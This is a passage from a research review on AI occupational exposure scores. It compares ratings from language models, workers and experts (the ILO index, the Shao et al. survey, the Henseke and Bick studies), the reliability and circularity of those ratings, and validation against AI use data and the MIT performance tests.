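Economists mostly use exposure scores to study what has happened to workers, so disagreement between raters matters most if it changes those results. Yin and colleagues tested whether it does with a difference-in-differences design, which compares how outcomes changed over time for more and less exposed groups. In data on individuals, the largest estimate from any rater was 2.4 times the smallest. In data on counties, the estimate went from significantly negative to positive but insignificant, depending on the rater. According to the Financial Times, AI appears to have slightly reduced employment when exposure is measured with the original scores, and to have slightly increased it when exposure is measured with Gemini's.

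Estimated effects can differ in size only because the models spread their scores differently. In the invented example above, A's scores are twice as spread out as B's, so the estimated effect of one extra point of exposure would be half as large with A's scores, even though both sets follow the same pattern. Stretching a scale cannot change the sign of an estimate, so the county result must have another cause, such as differences in how the models order or space the occupations. Even so, a significant negative estimate and an insignificant positive one can lie within each other's margins of error. The change of sign is a good reason not to rely on one rater, but it is weaker evidence that the two raters really support opposite conclusions.

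Ogut and Yin found much less sensitivity using standardised scores and 8.88 million survey records of US workers from 2015 to 2024. All four language models gave negative and significant employment estimates, ranging from −0.197 to −0.262, a ratio of only 1.3. They also report that estimates differ by a factor of eleven across six exposure measures, but one of the six is an index based on the text of AI patents. That index gave an estimate of +0.023 and correlated at no more than about 0.10 with any of the models' scores, so it seems to measure something else.

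The choice of years affected the estimate more than the choice of model did. Excluding 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic moved much office work into people's homes, changed the estimate from negative to +0.042, and it was no longer significant. Ogut and Yin therefore do not treat the negative result as an effect of AI.

Henseke and colleagues ran two analyses that show the choice of rater matters more for some questions than for others. Both used the percentile rank of each occupation's exposure, so differences in the overall level of the raters' scores could not affect the results.

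The first concerned the pay of 279,709 British employees. Between 2022 and the period from 2023 to early 2026, pay fell by about 2% in occupations 50 percentile points more exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. The estimate was negative and significant under all nine models, ranging from −0.018 to −0.023 log points. The gap had been narrowing since 2017, well before ChatGPT, so the result describes pay consistently across the models but does not estimate AI's effect.

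The second concerned new online job adverts. Here too, the estimate was at first negative under all nine models. The researchers then controlled for how much of each occupation's work people do from home, since remote work could have affected hiring in the same occupations over the same years. With this control, seven models gave significant positive estimates and two gave small negative ones. A researcher using GPT-5.5 would have found that adverts for an occupation rose by about 18% relative to one 50 percentile points less exposed, while a researcher using GPT-4o would have found almost no difference.

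The control has this effect because it removes most of what the models agree on. Exposure and remote work correlate at 0.82 across occupations, so remote work accounts for about 67% of the variation in exposure (0.82 squared). Suppose that another 10% is specific to one model and unrelated to remote work. After the control, that 10% makes up about 30% of the variation left for the analysis to use (10 of the remaining 33 percentage points). The pay analysis compares occupations across the whole range from manual to professional work, where the nine models largely agree. The adverts analysis also compares occupations only within the same broad group, which removes still more of what the models agree on.

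Henseke and colleagues calculate that disagreement between models accounts for about 5% of the uncertainty in the pay estimate and 98% in the adverts estimate with the remote-work control. The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated. Their margins of error for pay allow for errors shared by everyone in an occupation, while those for adverts allow only for errors shared within an occupation in one local area, even though an occupation has the same exposure score everywhere. Each model's adverts estimate is therefore probably less precise than it looks, which would reduce the 98%. The range of the nine estimates, from −0.015 to +0.167, does not depend on how the margins of error are calculated.

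### Studies that found close agreement

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink cite the instability that Yin, Vu and Persico found, but report that their own index is "highly robust" to the choice of model. The index estimates how feasible it would be to train AI on each of 17,951 O\*NET tasks using reinforcement learning, in which an AI system attempts a task many times and receives a reward for doing well.

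A model gives a score of zero to any task it classifies as requiring a physical body. It rates every other task from 1 to 10 on eight features, such as how easily someone can check the result and whether software can simulate the setting. The task's score is the average of these ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the main rater, and its occupation scores correlated at 0.971 with GPT-5.6 Luna's and 0.965 with GLM-5.3's.

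The table compares these results with the earlier ones.

| Source | Agreement on order | Highest mean divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues (mean) and Ogut and Yin (order) | 0.88 to 0.93 for occupations | 3.6 |
| Henseke and colleagues | 0.74 to 0.92 for cells | 1.6 |
| Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink | 0.97 for occupations, 0.87 to 0.90 for tasks | 1.1 |

The studies largely agree that models rank tasks in a similar order, since even the ratings described as unstable correlate highly. They still differ on how closely the models' scores match, and the rubric probably explains much of that difference. Under the Eloundou rubric, a slight change in where a model draws the line between E1 and E2 moves many tasks by half a point or more on a scale from 0 to 1. When the rating is an average of eight features, a small difference on one feature hardly changes it. The models in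 the newest study may also be more alike, so a fair test would have the same models use both rubrics.

Easy cases also account for much of the high correlation between models on the reinforcement-learning index. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave 43.9% of tasks a zero for being physical, and the three models agreed on about 94 to 95% of decisions about which tasks were physical. If the remaining tasks had an average score of 50 and a standard deviation of 15, and the models' scores for them were unrelated, agreement on every zero would still produce a correlation of about 0.83 across all tasks. With the models' actual rate of disagreement about which tasks are physical, the correlation would be about 0.74.

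Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink compare their index with GPT-4's beta scores and find that the correlation across occupations falls from 0.912 to 0.379 when they remove physical tasks. With the human annotators' beta scores, it falls from 0.854 to −0.102. The index and the beta scores measure different concepts, so these correlations do not measure how well the three newer models agree on office tasks. They do show that a very high overall correlation can hide little or no agreement on them.

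*The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used the largest panel, with fourteen models. The models scored 44,479 kinds of task, extracted from 752.6 million Chinese job adverts, on several dimensions, including how far a language model could take over the task. A single model's reliability was 0.81 on that dimension and ranged from 0.57 to 0.92 across all dimensions. The reliability of the fourteen-model average ranged from 0.95 to 0.99.

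These figures are closer to those from the British panel than they first appear. If r is the reliability of one rater, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k equally good raters:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With fourteen raters and r = 0.81, as in the Chinese study, the reliability of the average rating is 0.98. With nine raters and r = 0.75, as in the British study, it is 0.96. The individual models in the Chinese study were only slightly more consistent, and most of the high reliability comes from averaging many raters. Both results suggest that a panel can produce a stable ranking even when its members are not very reliable individually.

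### Errors that a panel cannot reveal

A stable ranking can still be wrong if all the raters make the same mistake. Henseke and colleagues attribute three quarters of the variation in their ratings to differences between cells, but they note that this share would also include any bias all nine models have in common. Their reliability of 0.96 therefore means that a similar panel would probably produce much the same ranking, but it does not measure how accurate that ranking is.

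More elaborate statistics can also miss errors that the models share. Ogut and Yin removed the component that their four language models had in common and found that the remaining errors were almost uncorrelated (below 0.1), but a bias shared by all four would have been in the component they removed. When they distorted every measure in the same way in simulated data, their check for distortions found almost nothing. *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* uses the differences between two Claude models to estimate that about 88% of the variation in their scores is genuine. This assumes that the two models make unrelated errors, which is doubtful for models from the same company.

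One plausible source of shared error is the rule of thumb that work is exposed if people do it at a computer. Ogut and Yin built an index from 232 O\*NET job attributes, without using any AI exposure scores. Occupations score high on it if they involve reading, programming and email, and low if they involve strength, manual dexterity and repairs. The index's rank correlation with their combined exposure score was 0.868. The models may have reached a similar ranking by reasoning carefully about each task, but a panel that only recognised office work would agree almost as well.

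The rule is probably right for many jobs but could be wrong for some. Power plant operators and railway conductors score low on the GPT-4 exposure measure but high on the reinforcement-learning index, because much of their work is monitoring and control, with results that are easy to check. That index also relies on model ratings, so its scores don't prove that these jobs are exposed. But if AI does become good at such work, every model in a panel following the rule would underrate these jobs' exposure.

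Asking more models to settle disputes does not solve the problem. While developing their index, Mouchel and colleagues asked three models from outside their panel and four people to choose between their label and an older benchmark label for disputed tasks, without telling them which was which. They did not use the result as evidence, partly because they had derived the benchmark labels from occupation averages instead of the original task labels. They also recognised that the model judges might prefer the new labels simply because models from 2026 share certain beliefs about AI. They suggest that a proper test would use annotators with experience in the occupations concerned.

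## Surveys of workers and experts

The GPT-4 and civil service comparisons measured models against the judgments of people who knew AI well. Another option is to ask the workers who do the jobs. Two large studies from 2025 surveyed both workers and experts, who disagreed often enough that a model's apparent accuracy would depend on which group it was compared with.

### The International Labour Organization's index

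In 2023, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, published an exposure index that relied on GPT-4's scores. *Generative AI and Jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025) presents a revised index that adds ratings from workers and experts. The revised index starts from Poland's national classification of occupations, which lists 29,753 tasks, about nine times as many as the international classification used for the first index.

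On their scale, 0 means that generative AI cannot automate a task and 1 means that it can do the task without a human operator. This is more demanding than the Eloundou rubric. If AI halves the time it takes to write a report, but a person still has to direct and check the work, the task would count as exposed under that rubric but might score only about 0.5 on this scale.

GPT-4, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash first scored every Polish task. All three gave clerical work the highest scores, but Gemini scored most tasks below 0.25 or above 0.6, while the two GPT models gave more scores in between. Gmyrek and colleagues found it hard to decide which model to follow, so they sought human judgments.

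Researchers surveyed 1,640 employed people in Poland through an online research platform. Each person used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate 35 tasks, drawn at random from the same broad occupational group as their own job. The survey covered 2,861 tasks across nine groups, such as managers, professionals and clerical workers. The researchers removed 105 people who had answered "don't know" too often, and then removed the remaining "don't know" answers. This left 52,558 ratings from 1,535 people, or about 18 per task.

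Specialists from the ILO, a Polish state research institute and Poland's labour ministry then reviewed 608 of the tasks. The researchers chose these by grouping tasks with similar content and worker scores, then drawing one to five from each group. They wanted experts who understood labour markets and did not require experience building AI, because they believe technologists tend to overstate what technology can do in a workplace. For example, earlier forecasts for garment production had often overlooked how hard it is for machines to sew soft fabric.

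Next, the researchers gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash each of the 608 tasks with the workers' and experts' average scores. Each model proposed a final score and explained it, and the researchers averaged the two proposals. The prompt described the workers as having practical knowledge and the experts as having more theoretical knowledge, so that the models would not automatically favor the experts' scores. For the 2,253 tasks that no expert had reviewed, the same models estimated an adjusted score, using the final scores of similar tasks as a guide.

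Finally, the researchers built an AI assistant to score new tasks. Its prompt for each task included the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tasks from the survey, plus the 30 closest in meaning to the new task. The assistant scored the 3,265 tasks in the international classification. The researchers rechecked 364 tasks whose scores had changed substantially since 2023 and settled the 64 hardest cases in a group discussion.

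To test the assistant, they held back a fifth of the surveyed tasks and compared its predictions with the final scores. The correlation was 0.895 and the average error 0.049 for tasks that experts had reviewed, compared with 0.796 and 0.068 for the rest. These are good results, but the scores it predicted came from GPT-4o and Gemini in the previous step, not directly from workers or experts. The assistant's prompt was also written for GPT-4o, so the test partly measures how well a model can reproduce scores it helped to set.

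### Where workers and experts disagreed

The table shows six of the largest differences between the two groups.

| Task | Workers | Experts | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weld using various methods and machines | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Run a card game, including dealing and payouts | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Install robots at new workstations | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Organise themed activities for different age groups | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
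| Make financial estimates for a household budget | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Keep records of classes held with children | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.30 |

Experts consistently gave manual tasks, including those of craft workers, machine operators and farmers, lower scores than workers did. They scored some clerical and professional tasks higher than workers did and others lower.

The experts are right about welding, because a system that produces text and images cannot hold a welding torch. The workers' 0.43 may partly reflect the survey's wording. The introduction distinguished generative AI from other AI, but the question itself was how much "artificial intelligence" could automate each task. Someone thinking of the welding robots used in factories could reasonably have chosen a high number. Unsure respondents may also have left the slider near the middle, which would raise the average for tasks that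 generative AI cannot do and lower it for tasks that it can do well, such as budget estimates.

In all six examples, the arbiters' final score is closer to the experts' score than to the workers'. The examples are extreme cases, so they do not show how often this happened across the 608 tasks. They suggest that describing the workers as the practical group did little to stop the models from favoring the experts' scores when the gap was large.

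### How much the workers knew

Half of respondents (50.1%) had never used generative AI, and another 26% used it only a few times a year. Most were therefore judging a technology they knew mainly from the news and the survey's short list of AI capabilities.

The workers were also mostly rating other people's tasks. Gmyrek and colleagues write that for 91.5% of the tasks, "respondents did not report performing a similar task in their work". This could mean that 91.5% of tasks had no rater who did similar work, or that 91.5% of individual ratings came from people who did not. Either way, most ratings came from people who did not do similar work. The survey drew 368 of the 8,715 tasks that the Polish list includes for professionals, and an accountant in that group could have had to rate an actor's task of developing an artistic concept for a role.

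People who did a similar task tended to give it a higher score, especially if they had more experience with AI. Scores were also higher among people who used AI daily or weekly, and among those who expected it to change their occupation greatly. Informed workers may see possibilities that others miss, in which case the survey average is too low for many tasks. But enthusiasts may overrate AI, and people whose work suits AI are more likely to have started using it. The researchers did not give informed respondents extra weight because they could not tell these explanations apart and the groups were small.

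The experts' scores depended partly on the workers' scores, because the experts saw the workers' average for each task and changed it only if they disagreed. People who are asked to correct a number usually change it too little, so the experts would probably have differed from the workers even more if they had scored the tasks without seeing the average.

The same problem affects the arbiters, whose scores correlated at 0.96. They differed by more than 0.2 on only three tasks. Gmyrek and colleagues take this as a sign that models converge once they have enough background knowledge. However, both arbiters had seen the same two human scores, and two arbiters who ignored the task entirely could agree just as well. Suppose that the midpoint between the human scores has a standard deviation of 0.15 across tasks, that the gap between them is 0.10, and that each arbiter picks a random point within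 the gap. A random point in an interval of length 0.10 has a variance of 0.10² / 12, so the correlation between the arbiters would be:

0.15² / (0.15² + 0.10² / 12) ≈ 0.96

These figures are invented, but they show that the high correlation could come almost entirely from the human scores. The first step is better evidence of how far the models agree, because they had no human scores to read at that point. The researchers could not decide between them at that step.

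Workers rated just under 10% of the Polish tasks, and experts rated only 2%. The average occupation scores 0.29 in the revised index, down from 0.30 in 2023. Scores for clerical occupations fell because GPT-4 had given tasks such as taking meeting notes and scheduling appointments scores of up to 0.9 in 2023, which the researchers now consider too optimistic. Scores rose for web developers, database specialists and some financial occupations. Some of these changes correct GPT-4's errors and others reflect AI's new capabilities since 2023, but the index does not separate the two.

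### What workers want and what experts think possible

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope et al., 2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. To avoid the problem of unfamiliar tasks, it showed workers only O\*NET tasks from their own occupation, and they skipped any they had never done. Before rating anything, the workers described their jobs aloud in a short recorded interview, which the researchers hoped would help them base their answers on their actual work.

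The workers rated each of 844 tasks from 1 to 5 by how much they wanted AI to do it for them. They also rated how much human involvement each task would need, on a scale from H1 (AI handles the task alone) through H3 (an equal partnership) to H5 (AI cannot function without continuous human involvement). Fifty-two AI researchers and engineers rated how far current AI could automate each task and used the same H1 to H5 scale to rate the human involvement it required.

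The workers' wishes and the experts' capability ratings had a correlation of only 0.17. The two groups were answering different questions, so this does not show that they disagree about AI. Workers may not want to hand over a task that AI does well. Editors, for example, gave writing stories and articles an average of 1.60, although drafting text was one of the first uses of language models. Tax preparers gave scheduling appointments the maximum of 5.00. Workers were generally less keen to automate tasks that they enjoyed or that they feared losing their jobs over.

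Noise in the ratings also lowers the correlation. After Shao and colleagues controlled for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, only about 5% of the remaining variation in their wishes came from differences between tasks. The rest came from differences between people rating the same task, or from chance. The survey collected an average of at most about eight ratings per task. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of eight such ratings has a reliability of about 0.30, and reaching 0.80 would take about 76 workers per task. If the average expert rating has a reliability of about 0.70, noise would reduce a true correlation of 0.37 to about 0.17.

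Shao and colleagues repeated the analysis on 238 tasks with a clearer signal, and the share of variation explained by differences between tasks rose to about 40%. But they had picked tasks that workers agreed about and whose averages were far from the overall mean, so a large rise was almost guaranteed. Other surveys also find differences between workers in the same job. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that fewer than half of workers use generative AI in most of the occupations and tasks where it has spread.

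The ratings of human involvement are a better test of whether workers and experts disagree. Workers were asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", which is close to what the experts judged, although Shao and colleagues describe the workers' answers as the level they desired. The most common answer from workers matched that from experts on 26.9% of tasks, compared with the 20% expected if two raters picked among the five levels at random. Workers called for more human involvement than experts on 47.5% of tasks and less on 25.6%.

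The workers may have known about complications that the experts overlooked, such as a client changing the brief halfway through. The workers also had a reason to overstate how much a task needs them. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that fears about job security or surveillance may have kept some people from answering honestly. It is impossible to tell from the ratings alone which explanation matters more.

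The experts did not agree especially well with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.539 for capability and 0.511 for human involvement. Both figures are higher than the 0.361 among the civil service reviewers, but Shao and colleagues had added reviews where needed to keep the standard deviation of the experts' ratings of each task within 1. If they calculated alpha after this step, the experts' first answers probably agreed less. The ratings also describe the AI systems of early 2025, when the experts judged that 16 of the 104 occupations, including computer programmers and travel agents, consisted mainly of tasks that AI could handle alone. The other 88 may need less human involvement now.

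### Tasks that the raters never see

The Stanford survey used GPT-4o to judge which occupations mainly involve computers and which of their tasks a person could finish on one. After further filters, such as how often workers do a task, 2,131 of O\*NET's 18,796 tasks remained. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), which collected thousands of worker evaluations, used a language model in a similar way and included only tasks for which the model predicted a time saving of more than 10%.

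Using a model to filter tasks before the survey saves money, because workers don't have to spend time on tasks that AI obviously can't do. Workers can then correct the model when it wrongly predicts that AI would save time on a task, but they never see the tasks for which it wrongly predicts no savings. Adding a small random sample of rejected tasks to the survey would show how often the model makes this second error.

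Other tasks are missing because nobody has put them on the list. In November 2026, Wang, Haupt and colleagues (2026) published task lists for six occupations in *TaskNet*, based on interviews with workers. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* that 132 interviews produced 2,726 task descriptions, which the researchers condensed into 202 statements. Analysts at the centre that runs O\*NET accepted all 202, though these may not have entered the public database. Of these statements, 79 had no counterpart in O\*NET and 58 refined an existing entry.

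EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database* (2026) reports that O\*NET has only 118 entries for the same six occupations, so 79 additions are a lot. Some may describe small parts of a job, so the longer list is not necessarily better. The researchers therefore checked both lists against reports from workers whose interviews they had not used. The new list covered 89% of the tasks these workers mentioned, and O\*NET covered 79%.

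This test somewhat favours the new list, because the list and the reports came from the same kind of interview. The new list's advantage was much smaller in employers' job adverts, where it covered 72.5% of the activities and O\*NET covered 70.2%. The interviews also missed things, since the new list matched only 75% of O\*NET's entries. Both lists are incomplete, so a researcher who wanted full coverage would do better to combine them.

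A missing task can make an exposure score too high or too low, even if every listed task is rated correctly. The invented grants officer from earlier had ten tasks and a beta of 0.40. Suppose interviews reveal four more tasks. If all four are E1, such as answering applicants' emails, beta rises to 8/14, or 0.57. If all four are E0, such as calming an upset partner organisation, it falls to 4/14, or 0.29. Nordqvist reports that the exposure estimates in the study moved in both directions.

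Adding raters would not fix this error, because they would all rate the same incomplete list. The gap is also likely to grow as people change how they work. EconoTimes reports that AI had created or reshaped five of the tasks, including designing prompts and checking AI-written legal material. A list without such tasks covers the work AI might take over but omits the work it adds.

### Whose judgement the models resemble

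In a direct comparison, models, workers and experts would answer the same question about the same tasks without seeing each other's answers. Neither of the two large studies does this. The ILO's experts saw the workers' scores, and its arbiters saw both groups' scores. In the Stanford study, language models helped to select tasks but did not rate them alongside the workers and experts.

The indirect evidence suggests models are closer to experts than to workers, at least on the broad contrast between office and manual work. Before seeing any human scores, the ILO's three models generally gave lower exposure scores to occupations with more physical tasks, and the experts corrected the workers' scores in the same direction. The civil service models also agreed closely with AI specialists.

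The models in the farming study, however, gave much higher scores than experts who had interviewed people in the jobs. The study is only weak evidence that models differ most from experts who have learned things that rarely appear in print, but such a pattern would make sense.

Workers and experts are each the better standard for different parts of a rating. To judge whether AI could halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality, a rater has to know what the task involves, what counts as good work and what current AI can do. Workers are the better source on the first two because they know about exceptions, unwritten rules and customers who will not accept a poor result. Experts are usually better on the third, as the welding scores show. Averaging the two groups' ratings does not combine their knowledge. For welding, the average of 0.43 and 0.05 is 0.24, which is still far too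 high because the technology being rated cannot weld.

Ratings from people who do the task and have already tried current AI on it would be a better standard. Few respondents in the ILO survey fitted this description, and those who came closest gave higher scores than the rest. Such people are easier to find in software or marketing than in welding or farming, and they may be unusually keen on AI. To reduce any bias from this enthusiasm, researchers could give randomly selected workers access to a current system and some practice with it before asking for their ratings.

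## Ratings compared with actual AI use and measured performance

Workers, experts and models can all misjudge what AI could do for a task. Data on where people already use AI and how well it performs provide another check on their ratings. Neither measures exposure perfectly. For example, an employer may ban a tool that would save time, and a worker may use AI for a task without halving the time it takes. But if the ratings are reasonably accurate, people should use AI more for highly rated tasks than for others, and it should succeed at them more often.

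### Reported use in Britain

Henseke and colleagues compared their nine models' ratings with survey answers from more than 5,700 British workers, who said between late 2023 and mid-2024 whether they used AI software at work. The AUROC was 0.72, meaning a randomly chosen AI user had a higher exposure score than a randomly chosen non-user 72% of the time. Over the survey period, estimated use rose from 31% to 47% in the fifth of jobs with the highest exposure scores and stayed below 10% in the fifth with the lowest.

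An exposure score could predict AI use simply because professionals use more software than manual workers, so the researchers also compared people within the same broad occupational class. A worker at the 75th percentile of exposure was still 22.6 percentage points more likely to report using AI than one at the 25th. To test whether their index contributed anything new, the researchers then added nine existing exposure measures. Five measures of earlier technologies barely changed the gap (22.0 points). Three measures of generative AI derived from human judgements reduced it to 16.0 points, and GPT-4's 2023 ratings reduced it to 15.4.

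About two thirds of the association remained, but this may be due as much to the workers' answers as to the models' ratings. The existing measures give everyone in an occupation the same score, whereas this index weights the models' ratings by how important each worker said each activity was in their own job. It can therefore distinguish an accountant who mostly writes reports from one who mostly meets clients. A fairer comparison would apply the same individual weights to the older ratings.

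Henseke and colleagues also used conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, as a check that does not depend on workers' answers. Anthropic had grouped these conversations into 630 clusters, such as drafting professional emails, and the researchers had a model match the clusters to the survey's 44 work activities. Within an occupation, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure went with a rise of about 26 percentile points in an activity's share of conversations. The relationship was positive and significant under all nine raters. The estimate is imprecise because there are only 44 activities, with a 95% interval of roughly 15 to 36 points.

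### A national US survey of use by task

Bick and colleagues have more recent and more detailed data. They surveyed about 5,000 US adults in each of four waves between August 2025 and May 2026. Each worker saw ten important tasks for their occupation and ticked the ones they did, then the ones for which they regularly used generative AI. By May 2026, 45% of workers used it in their jobs.

They compared these answers with GPT-4's three exposure scores from 2023 and with three older scores that did not use a language model as the rater. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) linked AI applications to the abilities that each occupation needs. Webb (2020) looked for overlap between job tasks and patents. Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) scored how well tasks suit machine learning. The table shows how much of the variation in use each score explains.

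| Score | Across occupations | Across groups of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alpha (E1 only) | 4.5% | 6.5% |
| GPT-4 beta (E1 + half of E2) | 40.2% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4 zeta (E1 + E2) | 49.6% | 43.9% |
| Felten and colleagues | 52.9% | – |
| Webb | 22.8% | – |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 0.6% | – |

Beta and zeta explain a good deal of the variation in AI use, and survey noise accounts for little of the rest. Rates of use in different survey waves correlated at about 0.8 for occupations and 0.75 for tasks, so the average of four waves has a reliability above 0.9 by the Spearman–Brown formula. For predicting which occupations would use AI, the score by Felten and colleagues, which predates ChatGPT, did slightly better than zeta, and having GPT-4 rate every task brought no visible advantage over this older method.

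Alpha did far worse than GPT-4's other two scores. This is surprising because alpha counts only tasks that a chatbot can speed up without extra software (E1), so people could have started using AI for them immediately. GPT-4 and the human annotators had also disagreed most about these tasks. Newer models seem to identify them better. When Mouchel and colleagues counted only E1 tasks, the correlation with observed Claude use across occupations was 0.51 for GPT-4's labels and 0.68 for the average of seven newer models. But the newer models also had extra background material and a rubric written for a 2026 system, which may explain some of the improvement.

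No exposure score can predict very well which individuals use AI. A worker's exact occupation explains only 17.6% of the variation in whether they use it at work, and zeta explains about 8%. The task explains about 11% of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it, and zeta explains 2.8%. Bick and colleagues found that the task and the worker's identity together explain 44%. Some people use AI for many of their tasks while others doing the same work do not, partly because people who have learned to use it for one task tend to try it on others.

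Predictions based on zeta put generative AI use among receptionists at 54%, but only 7.6% used it. Use was also far below the prediction for medical secretaries (17% against a predicted 61%) and above it for chief executives (80% against 52%). These are among the largest gaps between predicted and actual use, and some are probably noise. Bick and colleagues suggest that confidentiality rules and fixed procedures hold back clerical workers, while people with more autonomy can experiment. If so, GPT-4 could be right about what AI could do for a receptionist. It could also have overestimated this, as the ILO's researchers concluded about its scores for clerical tasks. Data on use can't distinguish between these explanations.

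The survey also reports that 61% of construction equipment operators and 49% of laundry workers use AI, which is hard to believe. The comparison includes occupations with as few as 20 respondents, so the largest gaps will tend to involve the least reliable figures.

### Why chat logs give a different picture

AI companies also publish data from their logs on how conversations with their assistants divide among tasks. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with these data for ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. The shares of use by task correlated at only 0.10 to 0.34 between the survey and the logs, and at 0.08 to 0.38 between different companies' logs. A few tasks cause most of this disagreement. Rank correlations, which are less sensitive to extreme values, were 0.35 to 0.57 between the survey and the logs and 0.62 to 0.69 among the logs.

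Much of the trouble comes from sorting conversations into O\*NET tasks without knowing the user's occupation. If an economics professor asks for help analysing data for a paper, the matching O\*NET activity is "Research topics in area of expertise". A classifier given only the chat text may file the request under data analysis, which O\*NET does not list for economics professors. More than 15% of ChatGPT use is classified as editing written material, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists that task. Most people who edit do so as part of another task, such as preparing a report.

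Even perfect sorting would not turn a share of chats into a rate of use, because the share depends on three quantities multiplied together:

chats about a task = amount of that work in the economy × share of workers using AI for it × chats per use

Suppose 20% of workers write newsletters and 10% of those use AI for it, while 2% write contracts and 50% of those use AI for it. If each user has one chat, newsletters produce twice as many chats as contracts, even though contract writers are five times as likely to use AI. The Claude comparison in the British study has the same weakness. The models gave their highest ratings to activities such as reading and writing documents, which may appear in many conversations partly because so many people do them.

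### The problem of circularity

Public talk about AI can push models' ratings and workers' reports of their own AI use in the same direction. Suppose 20% of planners and 20% of building inspectors use AI, but models rate planning higher and another 10% of planners describe their ordinary scheduling software as AI. A survey would then show 30% of planners and 20% of inspectors using AI, matching the models' ratings even though both groups use it at the same rate.

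Henseke and colleagues looked for signs of this but could not rule it out. Exposure also predicted the use of decision-support software, which the survey asked about without mentioning AI. This association was somewhat weaker than the one with AI use (0.178 against 0.226), but the two questions concern different technologies, so the difference does not measure the bias. Mislabelling is less likely in the US survey because it defines generative AI and names products such as ChatGPT, though people could still overstate or forget their use.

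Chat logs record AI use regardless of what workers call AI, but the models that sort them may make the same associations as the models that rate the tasks. To test this, Henseke and colleagues repeated the Claude comparison with other ways of matching conversations to activities. The difference rose from 26 to 29 percentile points when a DeepSeek model from outside the panel did the matching. It fell to 19 with a simpler program that only measures text similarity, but remained significant under every rater. Shared associations between models therefore probably do not explain the whole result.

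Testing GPT-4's 2023 exposure scores against Anthropic's published measure of Claude use by task is more directly circular. Mouchel and colleagues point out that the measure counts a task as used only if GPT-4 scored it at least 0.5. The test therefore cannot reveal tasks that GPT-4 wrongly rated as unexposed, because the measure sets their use to zero.

The effect on the results is large. In a test sample of 3,391 tasks, of which 257 had recorded use, GPT-4's scores had a respectable AUROC of 0.766. But 1,528 of the 3,134 tasks without recorded use had failed the filter, so GPT-4's scores were certain to rank them below every used task. Even if the scores were pure guesswork for all the other tasks, the AUROC would be:

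(1,528 × 1 + 1,606 × 0.5) / 3,134 ≈ 0.74

GPT-4's ratings had an AUROC of 0.543, close to chance, among the tasks that passed the filter. The averages of seven newer models' ratings reached 0.642 to 0.670 on the same tasks, so they contain some information about which of these tasks people bring to Claude.

Another concern is that newer models may have learned from reports of how people use AI. If so, their ratings would describe existing use better, but existing use would no longer be an independent test of them. Henseke and colleagues checked whether ratings shifted towards tasks with more AI use between an earlier and a later model from the same company. They found no significant shift in any of six pairs of models when they measured use with workers' reports. When they used Claude conversations instead, they found a shift in one pair, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where ratings rose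 for activities that accounted for more conversations.

Gemini 3.1 Pro may have produced this one result because it had absorbed descriptions of AI use, or because it assessed the work more accurately and so agreed more with what users had already discovered. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations. The five other results do not rule out drift, because successive models' job scores correlate at about 0.9, which leaves little change for the test to explain. Also, a view already reflected in the earliest models' ratings would not appear as drift.

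### How well AI performs the tasks

Performance tests avoid some of these problems, because someone judges the work itself. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, a preliminary study by Matthias Mertens, Neil Thompson and colleagues at MIT, is part of a project that turns more than 10,000 O\*NET tasks into realistic examples. Its first results cover over 3,000 tasks and 17,000 evaluations. People with experience of the job scored answers from more than 40 models on a scale of 1 to 9, based on how a manager would see them. A score of 7 or higher means the manager would accept the answer as at least minimally sufficient without edits.

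The models met this standard about 60% of the time. On tasks that take a person three to four hours, the success rate rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025. Success also depends heavily on the standard. For one-hour tasks, the study's fitted curves imply that 63% of answers were minimally sufficient, 52% were at least average and 28% were superior. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, are more than a year old, so current systems would probably do better. GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark in which professionals also judge AI work, covers about a tenth as many occupations as the study.

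The Remote Labor Index is a harder test because it gives AI agents whole freelance projects. Lund and colleagues report that the best agents completed only 2.5% of them acceptably when the index came out in 2025. That score is a baseline for tracking progress and doesn't show what current systems can do. Because AI improves quickly, an exposure rating of "current AI" can soon go out of date. The rating should also specify a system, since larger models in the MIT study did better than smaller ones released at the same time, mainly on short tasks.

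The most direct test of exposure ratings would correlate each task's rating with the share of acceptable answers. The MIT study allows a rough comparison, because GPT-4 first selected the tasks it rated as at least 10% faster with a language model. It selected 85% of legal tasks but only 29% of installation, maintenance and repair tasks. On the selected tasks, however, the success rate was lowest in legal work (47%) and highest in installation, maintenance and repair (73%).

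GPT-4's ratings may still be right. Most repair tasks are physical, and the few that involve text may be easy, while legal work may have to meet a higher standard before a manager accepts it. But AI evidently does not always perform well in fields where it can help with most tasks. Two fields out of 22 are weak evidence about the overall relationship. Even a full task-by-task correlation on these data would probably understate the ratings' accuracy, because it would leave out the tasks that GPT-4 rejected, on which models would presumably fail most often.

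### AI exposure or cognitive work

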